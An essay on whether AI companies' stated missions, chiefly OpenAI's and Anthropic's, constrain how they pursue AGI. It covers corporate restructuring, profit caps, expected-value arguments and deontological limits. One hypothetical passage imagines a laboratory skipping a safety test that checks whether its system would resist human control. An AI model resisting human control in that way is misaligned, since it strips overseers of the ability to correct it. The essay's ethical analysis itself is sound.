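# Should an AI developer's stated mission limit how it pursues artificial general intelligence?

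## The companies, their stated missions and the question

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI roughly means AI that does most human work better than people do. In its 2018 Charter, which sets out its principles for pursuing this mission, OpenAI says that it must stay at the cutting edge of the technology and that it expects to need substantial resources. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes the purchases to the company's belief in a future of universal prosperity.

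Anthropic's history is similar. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it five years ago to put safety first. It makes the chatbot Claude, and its leaders publicly warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest-ever initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

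The question is whether such a mission restricts the means a company may use or permits any that would achieve it. "Means" covers everything a developer does for its mission, including raising capital, racing rivals, releasing products, and building AGI itself. The same mission statement can support either answer. If AGI matters as much to humanity as these companies believe, a careful developer that runs out of money has failed at something important. But a mission to benefit everyone also gives people grounds to object when a company puts them at risk in pursuing it.

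### Artificial general intelligence

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, gave nearly the same definition in 2019, with "automated" in place of "highly autonomous". The definition is based on economic performance and doesn't require a system to be conscious or to think like a human. The Charter doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", whether manual labour is included, or who would decide when a system has met the definition.

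A system that met this definition would probably be the most valuable commercial product ever made, because it could do most of the work that employers now pay people to do. That ties the mission to commerce from the start, even if the developer gives its AGI away.

Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", with benefits and risks to match, in an announcement that OpenAI was setting up a company of its own. They imagined computerised doctors with more clinical experience than any human, at very low cost. They worried that an operator might specify an AGI's goals wrongly, that malicious people might subvert one, and that the economy might grow out of control without improving anybody's life. They gave two examples of what companies do when nobody checks them properly: loggers cutting down rain forests and cigarette makers getting children to smoke.

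### Charities, companies and public benefit corporations

The directors of an ordinary company run it for the financial benefit of its shareholders. They may also treat customers, workers and neighbours well, and the law often requires them to.

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its property for its charitable purpose and may not take a share of its earnings for themselves. But a charity can own a business, and outside investors in the business can take some of the profits. OpenAI used this arrangement from 2019 to 2025.

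A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares, says the company must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the specific public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. A shorter description on Anthropic's home page mentions only shareholders and the broader public. OpenAI's *Our structure* says its PBC is "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider the interests of all stakeholders, which sounds firmer than a requirement to balance them.

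Balancing is the weaker duty because it puts none of the three interests first. Ebrahim points out in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the board decides how to weigh them and what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. A PBC's directors can therefore favor shareholders over the mission in a particular decision and still meet their legal duty. OpenAI's PBC is under a stricter rule in one area. Its directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the company's restructuring.

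### The stated missions

OpenAI's current mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic says it exists for the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", to humanity's long-term benefit, and does not use the term AGI. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", appears on a page of its website titled *Finding humour in AI*. Elsewhere on the site, Google DeepMind writes that AGI could bring one of the greatest transformations in history. Because Google DeepMind is a division of an ordinary corporation, neither a charity nor a public benefit clause in a certificate of incorporation backs its statement.

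By contrast, the corporate mission of Meta, the owner of Facebook, was about human connection as of 2025, even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced in January 2024 that the company aimed to build general intelligence. Critics can fault Meta for racing on any moral or legal ground that applies to companies in general, but not for betraying a mission that made a promise about AGI and humanity.

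OpenAI's mission statement describes an outcome but doesn't specify who should bring it about. In its Charter, the company adds that it will try to build AGI directly but will "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead describe an activity, developing AI, and specify how they will do it only with the word "responsible" or "responsibly". Read literally, Google DeepMind's mission requires it to build AI, whereas OpenAI could fulfil its mission without ever building AGI. This reading deserves limited weight, since companies write mission statements partly for publicity and leave "responsible" and "benefit" undefined. Still, by OpenAI's own account, building AGI is one of several means to its mission, and it needs a justification like any other.

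OpenAI's mission statement was once longer. In 2015, its founders aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a post about its structure, OpenAI (2024) says it changed the wording in 2019 "to serve the same goal", but the newer wording already appears in its 2018 Charter. The company's tax filings took longer to change. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that older filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of the need for financial return, and that the filing for 2024 has neither phrase. Ebrahim concludes that OpenAI now puts profits above product safety.

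The filings are weak evidence that OpenAI changed its views in 2025. By then it had used the shorter sentence in public for seven years, and the Charter that contains it also has a passage on long-term safety. The deletions matter because the mission sentence now states OpenAI's goal without saying how OpenAI will pursue it. "Safely" had set a condition on that pursuit, and the phrase about financial return, though not quite a ban on profit, had described an organisation that commercial pressure would not steer.

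Anthropic's statement of its values can be read as limiting what the company does or as justifying it. *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the company's mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", which might mean that Anthropic would reject a profitable plan that conflicted with it. On the same page, Anthropic says it strives to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run" and is willing to be "very bold" for that reason, and such an aim can justify a great deal. Anthropic also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the safest systems, which would make competition one of the means of pursuing its mission.

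### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice but regards its mission as unchanged. Much of the argument about missions and means refers to its history.

- 2015: The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products and no revenue.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a suitable rival that comes close to AGI first.
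- 2019: To raise capital, OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controls, with a cap on the profits that investors and employees can take. Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive and reinstates him within a week.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its "recapitalization", which removes the cap and turns the for-profit arm into a PBC.
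- 2026: OpenAI files confidentially for a public share offering in June, then puts the offering off until 2027.

Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced the recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, both with the same mission. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Although the Foundation is a minority owner, it appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Ebrahim's inference that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control therefore confuses ownership with control.

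OpenAI still plans to go public but has not yet done so. It was valued at $852 billion in June, when it disclosed its IPO filing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety". Meanwhile, the company has continued to raise money privately, including an instalment in early November covered by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. According to the latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), from 1 December, the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its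 September proposal to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

If safety was the reason for the delay, OpenAI put its mission ahead of fundraising, at least for some months. Weak demand from investors would be an ordinary commercial reason to wait, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

### The question in December 2026

Anthropic's listing has made the question pressing. The company ended its first day of trading, 19 November, with a market value of $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) notes that few PBCs have listed shares and that those few are far smaller, so nobody has seen the duty to balance interests tested by shareholder pressure on this scale. Before these shareholders bought in, Anthropic had told them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage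 of the filing quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals do. By contrast, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), concludes from the filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. It adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, and that it has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Time may also be short, as the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely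 because AI does part of the work. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Arguments about these companies tend to mix three questions that need separate answers. One is the moral question of whether a company's mission limits the means it may use. A company that exists to benefit humanity might do wrong by taking a step that would be acceptable for another company, or it might be justified in taking steps that would be wrong for another. Answering this question requires explaining how goals and limits fit together, then examining the reasons the companies give, chiefly that the mission needs commercial capital and that a less careful rival would otherwise develop artificial general intelligence first.

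A mission such as "benefits all of humanity" does not settle whether a company should sign a contract for data centres or hold back a model. Whoever interprets the mission therefore has power over these decisions, and for now that is mostly the directors and executives of the company that wants to act.

The law determines who can enforce a developer's mission, but it does not settle the moral question, because a company can wrong the public in ways that no court will remedy. The legal position also differs between developers. OpenAI began as a charity and spent nearly a year negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could complete its recapitalization. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, with a public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. Google DeepMind's mission is only a statement on its website.

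## How a goal can limit the means used to reach it

### The end and the chosen means

OpenAI's stated goal is for AGI to benefit humanity, and building AGI is a means to that goal. OpenAI can therefore use its mission to justify a step only by showing how the step serves that goal. If the goal were simply for OpenAI to build AGI, any step that brought the company closer to AGI would serve it. Under the stated goal, someone also has to show that OpenAI's getting closer to AGI makes a good outcome more likely, which is an empirical claim that may be false.

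*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, relies heavily on this distinction. Its signatories, who include former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates, opposed a plan, which OpenAI later revised, to move control of AGI development from the nonprofit to a for-profit company. OpenAI is trying to build AGI, they wrote, "but building AGI is not its mission". They cited the company's articles of incorporation, which contrast benefit to all of humanity with "the private gain of any person", and a 2019 podcast in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that "the true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity". The signatories chose quotations that would help them stop the transaction, but the Charter's allowance for helping others to succeed supports them on this point.

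Building AGI may still be a very good means. OpenAI states in its Charter that policy work and safety advocacy alone are not enough, and the signatories agree that nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organisation building it. Other means depend on this one. Brockman and Sutskever presented the for-profit company of 2019 as a way "to better pursue this mission". Capital buys computing power, computing power helps to produce AGI, and producing AGI gives a company influence over how AGI turns out. If any of these links fails, the mission no longer justifies the steps before it. A company that raised the money and built AGI, but had to hand control to its creditors, would not have advanced its mission.

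### Four ways to exclude a means

A means can be out of bounds for any of four reasons.

- It defeats the end. A company that reaches AGI first by leaving out the safety work may produce exactly the AGI that harms humanity. The Charter expresses this worry about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".
- The wording of the end excludes it. If AGI made one group of investors immensely rich and did nothing for anybody else, it would not benefit "all of humanity", however smoothly the plan went. Altman once said that the value AGI might capture is "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".
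- Morality forbids it, whatever the company's goal. Stealing a rival's research or defrauding investors is wrong for a company with any mission or none.
- The company has promised not to use it. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause rules out competing with certain rivals in certain circumstances, although competing is normally permissible.

The four limits differ in what would lift them. Whether a means defeats the end depends on the facts, so evidence that a precaution was useless would remove the objection to leaving it out. A company can remove a limit set by the wording of its mission by rewriting the mission, as OpenAI did when it dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. A promise lapses if the people who received it release the company, and perhaps also if circumstances change enough. The moral ban on fraud is the hardest to lift. Nothing a company learns about AGI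 would weaken it unless very high stakes can override it, and the main disagreement is over whether they can.

### Three positions

The permissive view holds that a mission permits whatever best serves it. This is close to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge choices only by their outcomes. The two can differ in what they permit, because most missions cover only a small part of what matters. A hospital that lied and stole to help its patients would serve its mission while harming other people. But "benefits all of humanity" is so broad that almost any harm to people already counts against it. Someone who holds the permissive view can rule out means that would undermine the mission or that its wording excludes, but treats broken promises and wronged people as harms to weigh against the benefits.

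The limits view holds that a company may pursue its mission only by means that morality and its own promises allow. This view is related to deontology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar deontological theories hold that some choices are wrong no matter how good their consequences.

On the redundancy view, the mission adds nothing, because the same morality binds OpenAI, Meta and a cigarette maker, and an act that is wrong for one is wrong for all three. This usefully counters the idea that good intentions earn a company extra latitude, but it is less convincing as an argument against extra duties. *Not for Private Gain* says in a note that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. It objects that OpenAI committed itself to a higher standard and repeatedly benefited from doing so, including by receiving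 $130.5 million from donors who believed in the mission. That would give OpenAI a duty to those donors that Meta does not have.

Deontologists explain such cases by saying that some obligations belong to particular agents. Parents have duties to their own children that strangers don't share, and people who make promises have duties to the people they made them to. Those who hold the redundancy view can accept this by treating the mission as one more promise, but they then concede that having a mission can make a difference.

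### The large-stakes calculation

The best argument for the permissive view is a calculation of lives saved. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, a step that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation. This figure is an average over the possible outcomes, since the step changes nothing 999 times in 1,000 and saves everybody once.

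Almost any ordinary harm is small compared with 8 million lives. An industrial accident that killed 10,000 people would count one eight-hundredth as much, and a lie to investors or a broken contract far less. An executive could also sincerely claim a 0.1-point improvement from almost anything that strengthens a careful company, such as a bigger data centre, an earlier release or a smear against a competitor. The permissive view forbids harms that exceed the expected benefit, but few of a company's choices would cause that much harm.

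*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012), gives the best-known version of the calculation, which includes future people. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity with extinction or the permanent loss of its potential. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Bostrom proposed that altruists aim above all to maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, but he called this a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral ends. A company that cites the calculation to justify harming people goes further than he did.

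The estimate of 0.1 points is the weakest part of the calculation. Bostrom wrote that people who had studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10–20%, and that such figures relied heavily on subjective judgment. When experts' estimates are ten points apart, no company can detect a change of a tenth of a point. He also observed that when an analysis yields a very small probability, the chance that the analysis itself contains a serious flaw may easily be larger. A step that a company expects to lower the risk by 0.1 points might raise it by the same amount, and the expected loss would also be 8 million lives.

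Other philosophers hold non-aggregative views, which deny that small benefits to a great many people combine into one large claim that can outweigh a grave harm to one person. If each of the 8 billion gets a one-in-a-thousand better chance of survival, the expected total is 8 million lives saved, but no single person receives that total benefit. In a working paper on this conflict, Heikkinen advises people who reason from the size of the future to argue against non-aggregative views instead of trying to accommodate them.

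In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the claim that effects on the far future should settle today's most important decisions. They reject the objection that people need not act when they would barely change any particular person's prospects. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War was in that position, yet it seems clear that at least some such people were required to act. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that only a fanatic would act on a one-in-a-thousand chance, since sensible people wear a cycle helmet against risks of about one in a million. These replies are good enough that a critic of the permissive view does better to accept adding up small effects across many people and challenge what companies infer from it.

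### Necessity and proportion

Two tests can restrain a company that accepts that the stakes are high. A harmful means passes the test of necessity if no less harmful means would do as much for the end. It passes the test of proportion if the good it does is large enough relative to the harm. For the reasons just given, very high stakes allow almost any harmful means to pass the test of proportion, but they don't affect the test of necessity. Saving 8 million lives cannot justify a harm that the company could have avoided while still saving them.

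Greaves and MacAskill rely on a test of this sort. They hold that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They do not think this reasoning could justify atrocities, and they find a nearly absolute ban on violating serious constraints much more plausible. They add that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good without violating such a constraint. In their example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Their claim about alternatives generalises from history, and an AI company may deny that it applies when time is short, arguing that the harmless alternative is too slow if a reckless rival is a month behind. That reply depends on the argument from competition, which needs examining separately.

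*Not for Private Gain* applied both tests to OpenAI's 2025 plan. OpenAI said that investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found its cap on profits unfamiliar. The signatories answered that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying the structure required removing the nonprofit's control, since the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose. They also argued that OpenAI had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risk of dismantling its safeguards. The recapitalization later removed the profit cap but left the nonprofit in control, so giving up control had not been necessary.

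Whether a step is necessary depends on the goal. If the goal is for this company to build AGI first, almost anything that saves time will look necessary. If the goal is for AGI to benefit humanity, a step is necessary only if the company couldn't achieve that by slowing down, sharing its safety research, or helping someone else. For example, the signatories wrote that if OpenAI thought it essential for an American company to reach AGI before a Chinese one, it could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer. People who argue that a harmful step is necessary often replace the wider goal with the narrower one without saying so.

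### Nozick's side constraints

The limits view requires limits that still apply as the stakes rise. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he contrasted treating a moral rule as a goal with treating it as a side constraint. Someone whose goal is to minimise murder would kill one innocent person to prevent three murders, while someone who treats the ban on killing as a side constraint would refuse, even though more people would die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that for Nozick, even minimising violations of a right cannot justify violating it.

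Nozick's reason for his constraints is that persons are separate. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation for her later health, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Humanity is not a single person, so when a company sacrifices some people for others, those it sacrifices get nothing in return. Nozick applied his constraints to groups as well as individuals, writing that there are things "no person or group may do" to people, so a company's purpose does not exempt it from them.

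The argument has gaps. A consequentialist can hold that it is rational to reduce total harm, whoever suffers it, without imagining humanity as one enormous person. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of moving without justification from the claim that constraints hold to some extent to the claim that they hold entirely. Nozick also left open whether a constraint might be broken to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and an AI company could reply that its mission is to prevent such a horror.

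Threshold deontologists openly accept such an exception. On their view, a constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become dire enough, and beyond that point the consequences determine what is right. Torturing an innocent person might be wrong as a way of saving two lives but permissible as a way of saving a thousand. Some set a higher threshold for graver wrongs. No one has satisfactorily explained why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* uses the exception to defend Greaves and MacAskill. It argues that if moderate deontologists let even the most serious constraints yield when enough is at stake, a principle that applies only where no serious constraint is involved is very modest.

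With AGI, the exception could apply so often that the rule no longer limits anything. If the threshold is a thousand lives, 8 million expected lives exceed it 8,000 times over, and a company could claim that much is at stake every working day. One solution is to reserve the exception for disasters that are nearly certain without the forbidden act and that the act would very probably prevent. In the textbook case of a hidden nuclear device, we are told to assume that torture will save the city. An executive deciding whether to deceive a regulator has no comparable certainty about what the deception will achieve. Consequentialists can fairly object that this restriction gives 8 million expected deaths less weight than a thousand certain ones. Still, the restriction explains why people can accept an exception for the hidden bomb without granting AI companies a standing exemption from morality.

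Side constraints also fit deliberate harm better than risk, since everyone who drives a car exposes strangers to some risk without asking them. Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle of Catholic moral theology, the absolute ban covers only evils that people intend, either as an end or as a means. Good enough consequences may justify merely risking such evils. In a chapter on risk, Nozick allowed some violations of a person's rights on condition of full compensation, but required consent where compensation is impossible or very difficult. His rule is more demanding for AI developers, because nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction and no company has asked everyone in the world to consent to that risk.

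### Yudkowsky's argument from self-serving judgment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who now advocates a global ban on advanced AI, questions people's ability to judge when an end justifies the means, rather than the calculation itself. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that people who want power tend to believe sincerely that they would use it for everyone's good, and then tend to use it for their own, because their ancestors left more descendants by doing the same. If so, a person's belief that seizing power would help others is poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky compares the human mind to "corrupted hardware" whose errors look to its owner like plain facts about the world.

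If people would probably reach a conclusion whether or not it was true, their reaching it is weak evidence, even if they are honest and clever. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks a company's haste is equally likely to be good or bad for humanity. The company's executives, whose wealth and standing depend on going ahead, would judge the haste to be good 95% of the time if it were good and 80% of the time if it were bad. After hearing them judge it good, the outsider should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to only about 54%.

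Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, "even for the good of the tribe". He advises against limiting the rule to cases where the benefit only *seems* real, because people will answer that in their case it is real. Unlike Nozick, he does not think such prohibitions are right in themselves, and he calls his position "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". This is awkward for the permissive view, because someone who cares only about the mission still has to ask which way of deciding serves it best. They may serve it best by adopting firm rules and obeying them even when they calculate that an exception would be better.

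Yudkowsky's argument applies to fewer decisions than this might suggest. His examples are murder, cheating to gain power, and stealing from banks to fund good causes, all of which people already recognise as wrong. Leasing a data centre is not widely seen as wrong, so his argument supports distrusting the company's reasons for doing it, and perhaps finding a judge with less to gain, but not abstaining. He also concedes that refusing ever to consider a hard trade-off would be evasive, since every legal system implicitly accepts imprisoning some innocent people in order to convict the guilty. His evolutionary premise concerns individual human brains rather than companies, though people run companies and often own shares in them. The bias could in theory run the other way, and he imagines creatures so worried about harming others that they would need a rule against excessive restraint, but AI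 companies have shown little sign of that problem.

### A laboratory that skips a safety test

Suppose a laboratory's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and it has one safety test left to run before the last stage of training. The 30-day test checks for signs that the finished system would resist human control. The laboratory can reach AGI a month sooner by skipping the test.

On the permissive view, the laboratory should compare the lives the test would save with the lives lost to delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for speed because 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. A thirty-day delay would then lead to up to 5.1 million deaths, on the generous assumption that AGI would prevent every death from its first day. If the test lowers the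 chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 8 million lives in expectation and the laboratory should run it, but at 0.05 points it saves only 4 million and the laboratory should skip it. The break-even point is about 0.064 points. Nobody knows how to measure such a reduction, and the laboratory estimating it is the one that wants to go ahead.

The answer also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. In its simplest model, they have 40 years left to live on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds. Launching it at once is therefore better than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. In his fuller models, which allow AI to become safer over time, waiting is better when the initial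 risk is substantial, though typically for less than ten years. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future people of his earlier paper, a test that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves ten trillion lives in expectation, and a month's delay hardly matters. "All of humanity" could mean only existing people or include future people too. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the narrower choice all things considered. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

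Someone who holds the limits view would first ask whether the laboratory needs to skip the test. Bostrom himself suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so the laboratory could finish training and test the system before releasing it. That alternative fails if the system might be dangerous as soon as it runs on the laboratory's own computers. The laboratory would then be exposing billions of people to a risk they have not accepted and for which it could not compensate them. It might argue, under the doctrine of double effect, that it does not intend the harm, but that would not excuse hiding the skipped test from the public, which is deliberate deception. If the laboratory had published a commitment to run the test, it would also be breaking its word. The limits view therefore favours testing, except where the test is nearly worthless or the delay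 would itself do grave harm.

The redundancy view reaches the same verdict more simply. A purely commercial laboratory that skipped the test would endanger the same people just as much, so the mission neither excuses the act nor makes it worse. The two views would disagree only about a different kind of test, such as one that checks whether the system is as useful to speakers of Swahili as to speakers of English. A commercial laboratory that had promised nothing to anyone could skip that test and sell a product that works best in English, as many companies do. A laboratory whose stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity would find it harder to justify skipping it, because its mission gives it a reason to care about the result.

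## The argument that the mission requires commercial scale

Developing the most capable AI systems costs billions of dollars. OpenAI defends its commercial activity mainly by arguing that a charity funded by donations could never raise that much money. This argument from scale has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer can influence how AGI turns out only if it works at the frontier, on the most capable systems of the day.
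2. Working at the frontier takes vast computing power.
3. Donations cannot pay for that computing power.
4. Investors will pay for it if they can expect a return.
5. A developer that wants AGI to benefit humanity should therefore run a business that offers investors a return.

### How OpenAI made the argument

When it announced its for-profit company, OpenAI (2019) argued that its mission required commercial scale. It had learned that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power", and it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. At the time it had about 100 employees, planned to develop technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. In July 2019 it said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus"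 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). It chose instead to license some of its technology to Microsoft, and it released ChatGPT three years later.

By May 2025 OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares. Its lawyers explained why in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general answering a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They wrote that the language model GPT-3 (2020) had used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 (2018). That is a doubling every seven or eight weeks. They also wrote that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. Many potential investors, they said, had declined to invest in OpenAI because it did not offer conventional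 equity, and those who did invest had made their funding conditional on a change in its structure.

In the letter, the lawyers put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars, which is hard to believe because OpenAI is not publicly known to have raised much more than $1 billion by 2020. The cloud company Lambda estimated at the time that the training run alone would cost about $4.6 million. The argument does not depend on the lawyers' figure, since later models have cost far more.

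The lawyers' point about investors also deserves somewhat less weight. They named no investor and gave no sums. Investors in two funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to ask for tens of billions of dollars back if OpenAI missed restructuring deadlines. By agreeing to those terms, OpenAI helped create the pressure it then cited as a reason for restructuring.

In his April 2026 statement of principles, Altman widened the argument. He gave OpenAI's goal as putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which means building a great deal of infrastructure and driving down its cost. A company that intends to serve everyone needs as much computing power as they will use, not just the amount a research laboratory needs to train its next model. On this version of the argument, there is therefore no obvious point at which the company has raised enough money.

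### The profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI's founders foresaw that investors' interests might conflict with the mission, and the profit cap was one of their safeguards. The company agreed with each investor on a maximum total return, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round the maximum was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. In an example from TechCrunch, a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion. Investors also signed documents accepting that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake.

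A cap that high matters only if the company becomes extremely profitable. OpenAI designed it for that case, because it expected a successful AGI to create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe to investors and staff. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. Competition would make hundredfold returns less likely, but investors who thought they would never reach the cap had little to gain from its removal, apart from simplicity.

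The recapitalization replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received 26% of them. Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Let *V* be the total value that all owners eventually receive, and *C* the sum of the investors' and employees' caps. Under the old arrangement, leaving aside a smaller capped stake that the nonprofit also held, it would receive *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. Under the new one, it receives 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. The table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for *C*.

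| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on the futures the cap existed for, those in which AGI makes OpenAI immensely rich. In exchange, it got a share of more ordinary success and a warrant, which is a right to further shares. According to OpenAI, the warrant brings "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion when the deal closed, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion, even before counting any new shares. OpenAI's description of the deal does not give the warrant's size, and Not For Private Gain lists its value as unspecified.

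Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair price would leave the nonprofit with over half of the company, since it was selling a claim worth trillions if AGI went well. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* contrasts this argument with OpenAI's answer, the nonprofit's warrant. OpenAI can also reply that the company's value is not fixed. If the cap on returns had driven investors away, the company might have fallen behind, and the nonprofit's remaining share might have been worth very little. This is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how many investors would have stayed away.

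The nonprofit did get its wealth sooner. Taylor described the new structure as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives" and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of that year-end total. The Foundation had held the new stake for only two months when the year ended, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so the grants for 2026 will be a better test of whether commercial success pays for charitable work.

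Ownership has probably shifted a little since. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% and had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI's February funding round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, as Parameter reported. At that price, the new investors would own about 14% of the company. Once OpenAI had issued all their shares, a 26% stake would shrink to about 22%, unless its terms protected it.

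### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

As a second safeguard, from 2019 Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so that OpenAI's largest investor would have no commercial rights to AGI, which was supposed to benefit everyone.

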